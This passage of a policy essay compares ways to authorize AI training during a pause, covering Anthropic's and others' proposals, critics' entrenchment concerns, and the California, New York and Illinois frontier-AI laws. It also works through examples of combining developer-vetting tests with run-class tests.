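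His November outline came closer to that question, since it would let the government block a training run inside a company as well as a release. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the combined effect as close to a licence to train. Amodei had earlier suggested limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds, which a company could cross only if its safety and security had improved to match. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

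VandeHei and Allen reported that David Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture" because large labs could absorb its fixed costs and developers of small custom models could not. Evidence from the GDPR gives him some support, but his objection seems to apply to a different proposal. If the rules cover only companies near the frontier, most makers of small custom models will never have to follow them. His objection would become serious if the government later extended the rules to smaller models, as some safety advocates might want, since people can download such models and remove their safeguards.

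In September, Sacks argued for an alternative, that product liability should discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability needs no list of approved companies, so it would avoid two of the problems with trusted status, the missing record and the slanted criteria. But a court acts after the damage, and a pause exists because some people think the damage could be too large for any company to pay for. Liability can also entrench large firms, because a small developer may be less able to survive a lawsuit.

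Some critics look mainly at Anthropic's motives. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at its recent rate. Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but that his sincerity doesn't matter much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei has consistently called only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making its rivals adopt the testing and audits it already does. Karpf (2026) added in a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public.

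Karpf doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent. Bank supervisors also work among a bank's employees, but the government requires them to be there and can impose huge fines, and an evaluator invited by the company has no such backing. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the company's employees would end up applying for jobs there, while evaluators paid the same would depend on the industry's money. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. If such evaluators advised on who deserved trusted status, they could, even without taking bribes, favour the companies that might later employ them.

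This criticism of Amodei is partly out of date, because his November outline asks for legal powers over companies like his own. Anthropic has also accepted some limits on itself. During the first 14 days of a new model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on more capable ones, and it has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the 14-day period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's shares still rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, as Parekh notes. One morning's trading doesn't show whether investors thought the limits would cost the company little, thought regulation would help it, or were reacting to something unrelated.

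The waiting period could work against the leader. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law, compared with Anthropic's 14. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by four months, and the law applies the wait only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does. A rival that is only catching up wouldn't have to wait. The leader could still make progress without its newest model's help, but if that help mattered a great deal, it could lose between half and three-quarters of its lead. A company that wanted only to protect its position probably wouldn't design such a rule, but it might welcome a threshold that required security few newcomers could afford. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Its own models did much of the finding, and a new company would have no such models.

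A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which leaked in October, points to a different kind of influence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wrote the draft because policymakers had asked what its policy ideas would look like as legislation, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. His statement appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

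If Hashim is right, the draft fits the fear of weak regulation that experts expressed in the study by Wei and colleagues. It doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic wants rules so demanding that only it can meet them. A pause authority should prepare for both kinds of pressure, since a company might ask for strict entry conditions in public and lenient enforcement in private.

### How much entrenchment there would be

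Defenders of licensing usually answer that high thresholds exempt small firms. Altman made this argument in 2023, and several recent laws and bills apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, reports that start-ups dispute whether these exemptions free them from the burden, and suggests paying more attention to developers' experience than to a bill's promised effects. In any case, the argument works only when the threshold determines which firms must follow a rule. During a pause, a small firm exempt from vetting would lack permission to train unless its runs fell in the free band or a permitted class.

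They can also argue that there is little competition left to lose. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observes that the cost of developing AI and the structure of its supply chain already favour the incumbents, which control much of the computing infrastructure, data and sales channels. On that view, the market is becoming less competitive even without licensing. Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee that governments should promote competition by removing old regulatory barriers and resisting new ones. He expects AI to help small teams compete with large companies in many industries. This is compatible with CSET's claim, because AI could make it easier to start a film studio while remaining very expensive to develop.

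The argument is a good one for today's largest models, because so few companies can afford to train them that a vetting process which all the current leaders passed would exclude hardly anyone else. But a pause would forbid those training runs. Under the MIRI draft, the largest ordinary run would cost about a million dollars, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. If only trusted developers could make such runs without a long wait, the regulator would concentrate a part of the market that had been open, as the frontier is already concentrated. Entrenchment is therefore a bigger problem for trusted status during a strict pause than it was for the licences that Altman proposed.

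A company can also want a good rule for selfish reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the laws were good for business. The bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong. MIRI has no models to sell, and it wants much stricter limits than Amodei does, so the general case for restricting training can't be merely a trick by the leading labs.

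An adviser's motives matter more on questions of detail. Few legislators can judge whether a security standard needs to mention separate clusters, so they rely on advice, and they should discount it when the adviser would profit from it. They could discount Meta's advice on open models in the same way. For any condition in a trusted-status scheme, they might ask for evidence that it prevents a particular harm and that a small developer couldn't prevent the same harm by cheaper means. A condition that fails either test is probably protecting some company from competition.

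### Remedies

Published criteria have the best evidence behind them. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) examines how long American regulators took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first company with a new type of device waited about seven months (34%) longer than the companies that followed it. The technology's novelty explained little of the delay, and approval became considerably faster after the regulator published objective guidelines. Small firms were less likely to be first, which fits the idea that they could least afford the wait.

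Trusted status has much the same problem, because the regulator will also be learning how to do its job from the first applicants. The criteria should describe results and leave the method open. A criterion such as "hired attackers could not copy the parameters in 30 days" is fairer to a small developer than a list of equipment that a large one owns. Some tests would have to stay secret, or applicants would prepare only for the tests they knew about. Conflict-of-interest rules like those Blumenthal and Hawley proposed would also help, particularly a ban on evaluators joining a company soon after vetting it.

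Provisional status could largely solve the problem that new developers have no track record. Since 2013, British regulators have been able to authorize a new bank with restrictions, typically a £50,000 limit on its total deposits, while it finishes hiring and building its systems. The online bank Monzo received a restricted licence in August 2016 and had the restrictions lifted in April 2017. A new AI developer might similarly get permission to train up to 10²³ FLOP, with inspectors auditing every run, and earn full status after a year without serious faults. The restrictions protect the public while the regulator learns about the newcomer, which can still do useful work. But inspectors would have to spend more time on provisional developers than on established ones, so an understaffed agency might admit very few.

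A rejected developer should also get written reasons and an appeal to somebody who didn't make the decision. In his November outline, Amodei asks for a defined process so that the government can't block training secretly or arbitrarily. Appeals need a deadline, because a start-up could run out of money while waiting for a decision. The developer shouldn't be allowed to begin the run in the meantime, since the regulator couldn't undo the result if it won the appeal. Appeals also don't help developers that couldn't afford to apply. A regulator might let rivals challenge approvals as well, although large companies could then use appeals to delay small ones.

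Expiry dates are less clearly helpful. If every authorization ended after two years, an incumbent couldn't rely on a reputation it had earned long ago, and the regulator would have a regular chance to update its criteria. But renewal is another fixed cost. SK hynix's experience with annual licences for its Chinese factory also suggests that governments can use renewals to bargain over other things, and a large company has more to offer. A short renewal form for small developers with no reported problems would reduce the cost. An expiry date for the criteria themselves might do more good than one for each company's status, because the regulator would have to justify every condition again rather than let old ones accumulate.

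Shared services would lower the costs for small developers. A government could run a secure data centre where approved staff handled the guards, access logs and break-in tests, and small developers could rent time there. If 40 developers shared a centre whose security cost $20 million a year, each would pay $500,000 a year. That would be reasonable for a start-up but still about 17 times the cost of the hospitals' training run, so the hospitals would be better off with a run class. The centre would also be an attractive target for thieves. A leading AI or cloud company should probably not own it, because the owner would learn what its competitors were training.

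None of these measures would unfreeze the ranking of labs, because vetting isn't what froze it. A regulator could avoid entrenching the leaders further by giving trusted developers shorter waits but the same limit on run size as everyone else. It could also require the owners of the strongest existing models to sell access to rivals on the same terms as to other customers. Rivals could then build competing products, but the leaders would still own the underlying models. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees consider their companies' strongest internal models unsafe to release. If they are right, widening access to those models would be a poor way to promote competition.

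## Systems that test both the developer and the run

A single rule can test both the developer and the training run. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law whose duties depend on the size of a company's training run and on the company's revenue. Federal proposals from Anthropic and the advocacy group ARI also use both kinds of test. All of these rules determine which companies have duties, and none would authorize training during a pause, but they show how people write the two tests and where each leaves a gap.

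### Three state laws with the same thresholds

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A foundation model must be trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that can only outline tumours would therefore be exempt, however large it was.

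A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model it releases and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A company therefore has duties only if its training run is large enough, and has more of them if its revenue is also above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of structure two months earlier, in which the model triggers duties that concern the whole company.

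New York's RAISE Act originally tested spending instead of revenue. The first version applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Lawmakers later adopted California's definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

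Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same two thresholds. From 2028, it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

New York's switch from spending to revenue matters for well-funded start-ups. Suppose a company with no product spends $400 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The first version of the law would have treated it as a large developer, but the final version gives it only the basic duties, even though having no customers doesn't make its model safer.

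The New York and Illinois laws also contain a provision that resembles a permission rule. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must list the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts. Officials can ask for more information, but neither law has a procedure for reviewing a training run, so the provision resembles trusted-developer status granted without vetting. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, which over a year is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, though other penalties may also apply.

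### The triggers in the federal proposals

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply federal duties to companies that develop models requiring more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover some well-funded start-ups that a revenue test misses. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

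ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a higher compute threshold and a lower financial one: it would apply to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI calls compute an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on what models can do.

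OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on the three state laws and refers to "large frontier developers" and "the most capable frontier models", but gives no figures. Khan (2026), in a critical commentary with the same title, compares the required audits and evaluations to a tollbooth for start-ups about to join the frontier. Khan argues that nobody can tell whether the plan would protect new companies or entrench established ones until someone sets the threshold and decides who pays.

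| Law or proposal | Test of the run | Test of the developer | Effect of meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | General-purpose model, more than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in gross revenue last year, with affiliates | Full duties; the run test alone brings basic ones |
| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Full duties |
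| ARI | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | Full duties |
| OpenAI | No figure | No figure | Not specified |

### Why these rules can't authorize training

A company could comply with all of these rules and still not be allowed to train during a pause. If the pause banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as the MIRI draft ordinarily would, the state laws' threshold would be a hundred times the legal limit. The state laws would then apply only to models trained before the pause or trained illegally.

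Lawmakers also couldn't fix this just by lowering the thresholds. A second test makes a coverage rule more lenient, because a company can avoid the full duties by staying below either threshold, but it makes a permission rule stricter, because failing either test is enough for a refusal.

Exemptions would also have a different effect in a pause. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, which saves them some paperwork. The same exemption from a pause would let a university train a model of any size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them aren't frontier developers under the New York law. A company that downloads a powerful model and trains it a little further also seems to fall outside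 the definition, because it hasn't used 10²⁶ operations itself. During a pause, this further training could be one of the most dangerous things a small company does.

The federal proposals also differ from a pause in what happens if officials do nothing. All three let a developer train without asking first, whereas during a pause it may not train above the limit until a permission applies. OpenAI would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. ARI would let the government halt a developer's work in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Anthropic's framework suggests ways to block the release of dangerous models but not their training.

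The state laws could still help a pause regulator by producing evidence for decisions about trusted status. Under the Illinois law, auditors can't have a financial interest in the developer, their pay can't depend on their findings, and they must assess the developer's internal controls. But they check whether a company follows the law and its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good enough. ARI treats that as a separate question, which the government must always answer itself. A start-up would also have no audit report to submit, because only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor.

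### Three ways to combine the tests

The strictest option is to allow a run only if the developer has trusted status and the run fits a permitted class, including the limit on size. Even a developer with a small, harmless run would have to pass the vetting. BIS does something similar for data centres when it approves a particular operator to receive particular goods at a particular site.

A regulator could instead require only one of the two tests to be met, so that trusted developers could train any model and everyone else could carry out any training run of a permitted type. This system needs the fewest individual licences.

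Under the third option, a run may go ahead only if it belongs to a permitted class, and the developer's trusted status changes only the waiting time and reporting. For example, an unknown developer might have to deposit its code and data hashes 30 days before starting and give inspectors live access to its logs. A trusted developer with the same run could start on the day it filed and report once a month. Inspectors could use the 30 days to check that the unknown developer's run fitted the class. If they raised no objection in that time, the developer could begin. This differs from an individual licence because nobody has to approve the run.

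### Four applicants

Suppose the regulator permits any training run of up to 10²⁴ FLOP that starts from scratch, whatever the model is for. This rule would be more permissive than the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted, which requires a licence for much smaller runs. Where trusted status alone is enough for authorization, runs can be any size.

Suppose four developers apply for authorization. A trusted lab wants to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and a start-up unknown to the regulator wants to do the same run. A hospital group without trusted status wants to train an imaging model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using only scans. Another trusted lab wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the table, "no" means that the applicant has no standing authorization, though it might still get an individual licence if the pause allowed one for a run of that size.

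| Applicant | Status alone | Run class alone | Both required | Either accepted | Class decides, status changes the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted lab, general-purpose, 5 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once |
| Unknown start-up, general-purpose, 5 × 10²³ | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, after 30 days |
| Hospital group, imaging, 2 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trusted lab, general-purpose, 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

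All five rules allow a trusted lab to do the smaller run. Anyone who considers that run too dangerous should want a lower FLOP limit. Under the rules that require only trusted status or a pass on either test, they should also want that limit to apply to trusted labs.

The start-up's model would be the same as the lab's, so if the danger lies in the model, refusing only the start-up is a mistake. Somebody who worries more about careless developers might still want to refuse it. Theft is a weak reason to do so when the class is open to everyone, because a thief would get a model that anybody could legally train for about $500,000, by MIRI's estimate. A better reason is that a careless or dishonest start-up might train past the limit or use undeclared data.

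The hospital group couldn't train its model under any of the rules, although the model would only be able to read scans. This is a mistake on almost any view of the risk. Combining the tests can't correct it, because the group fails both. If the group passed vetting and gained trusted status, it could train under the rule that tests only status and the rule that accepts either test, but the size limit would still stop it under the other three. A better remedy is a separate class for imaging models, with a limit of, say, 10²⁵ FLOP. The group could then train under every rule except the two that require trusted status.

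The larger general-purpose run is the hardest case. If a careful team can control a model three times over the limit, refusing the lab means losing a useful model. If it can't, a rule that requires only trusted status and a rule that accepts either test would both allow what the pause was supposed to prevent. Both rules would also allow a run a hundred times larger. They would hardly pause frontier training at all, because the labs most able to exceed the limit are also the most likely to have trusted status.

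### Which rule suits which fear

Nobody has measured how often either test would be wrong, but invented figures can show how the mistakes combine. Suppose vetting passes 90% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones, and the permitted class includes 90% of ordinary runs and 10% of those that would produce a dangerous model. Assume also that the two tests' mistakes are independent. If a regulator requires both tests, an applicant's chance of approval is the product of its chances of passing each. If either is enough, the regulator refuses only applicants that fail both.

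| Rule | Dangerous models from careful firms that get through | Ordinary runs by careless firms that get through | Ordinary runs by careful firms that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status alone | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Run class alone | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Both required | 9% | 9% | 19% |
| Either accepted | 91% | 91% | 1% |
| Class decides, status changes the wait | 10% | 90%, or fewer if inspectors object during the wait | 10% |

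A regulator that mainly fears a dangerous model from a careful firm should limit every developer to the permitted class of runs, whether or not trusted developers get a shorter wait. Also requiring trusted status would lower the share of such models that gets through only from 10% to 9%, because careful firms usually pass the vetting. The regulator would do better to tighten the definition of the class, for example by lowering the FLOP limit or adding a list of approved techniques.

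Requiring both tests lets through 9% of small runs by careless firms, instead of the 90% that the class alone lets through. But it subjects every small developer to vetting, which could cost far more than the training itself. Turning some of the vetting into conditions on the run is cheaper. The rules for the class might require the developer to keep the model on a machine without an internet connection and leave a meter running throughout. An inspector can check both on site without judging the company. These conditions wouldn't catch a manager who ignores warnings, so there is still a good case for requiring both tests for runs near the limit.

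The figures for requiring both tests overstate the protection against dishonest firms. A developer that can deceive officials about its security can probably also deceive them about its data, in which case the second test adds little protection.

Accepting either test would refuse only 1% of ordinary runs by careful firms, which might appeal to people who worry mostly about competition. The start-up could train, but only approved companies could build anything above the limit. Requiring both tests would stop more than 19% of ordinary runs by careful newcomers, because vetting would probably reject many careful firms that had no record. If vetting rejected 60% of those firms, requiring both tests would stop 64% of their ordinary runs.

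Of the five rules, the one that considers only the class of run is the fairest to newcomers. Letting trusted developers skip the wait comes close if the wait is short. With 1,000 H100s at half their peak speed, the start-up's run would take about 12 days. If it had to wait 30 days before each run, it could complete eight or nine a year, while a trusted rival with the same chips completed 30. The start-up could file for its next run while the current one was training, but only if it didn't need the current run's results to design the next. A five-day wait would allow about 21 runs a year and let the start-up build a record sooner.
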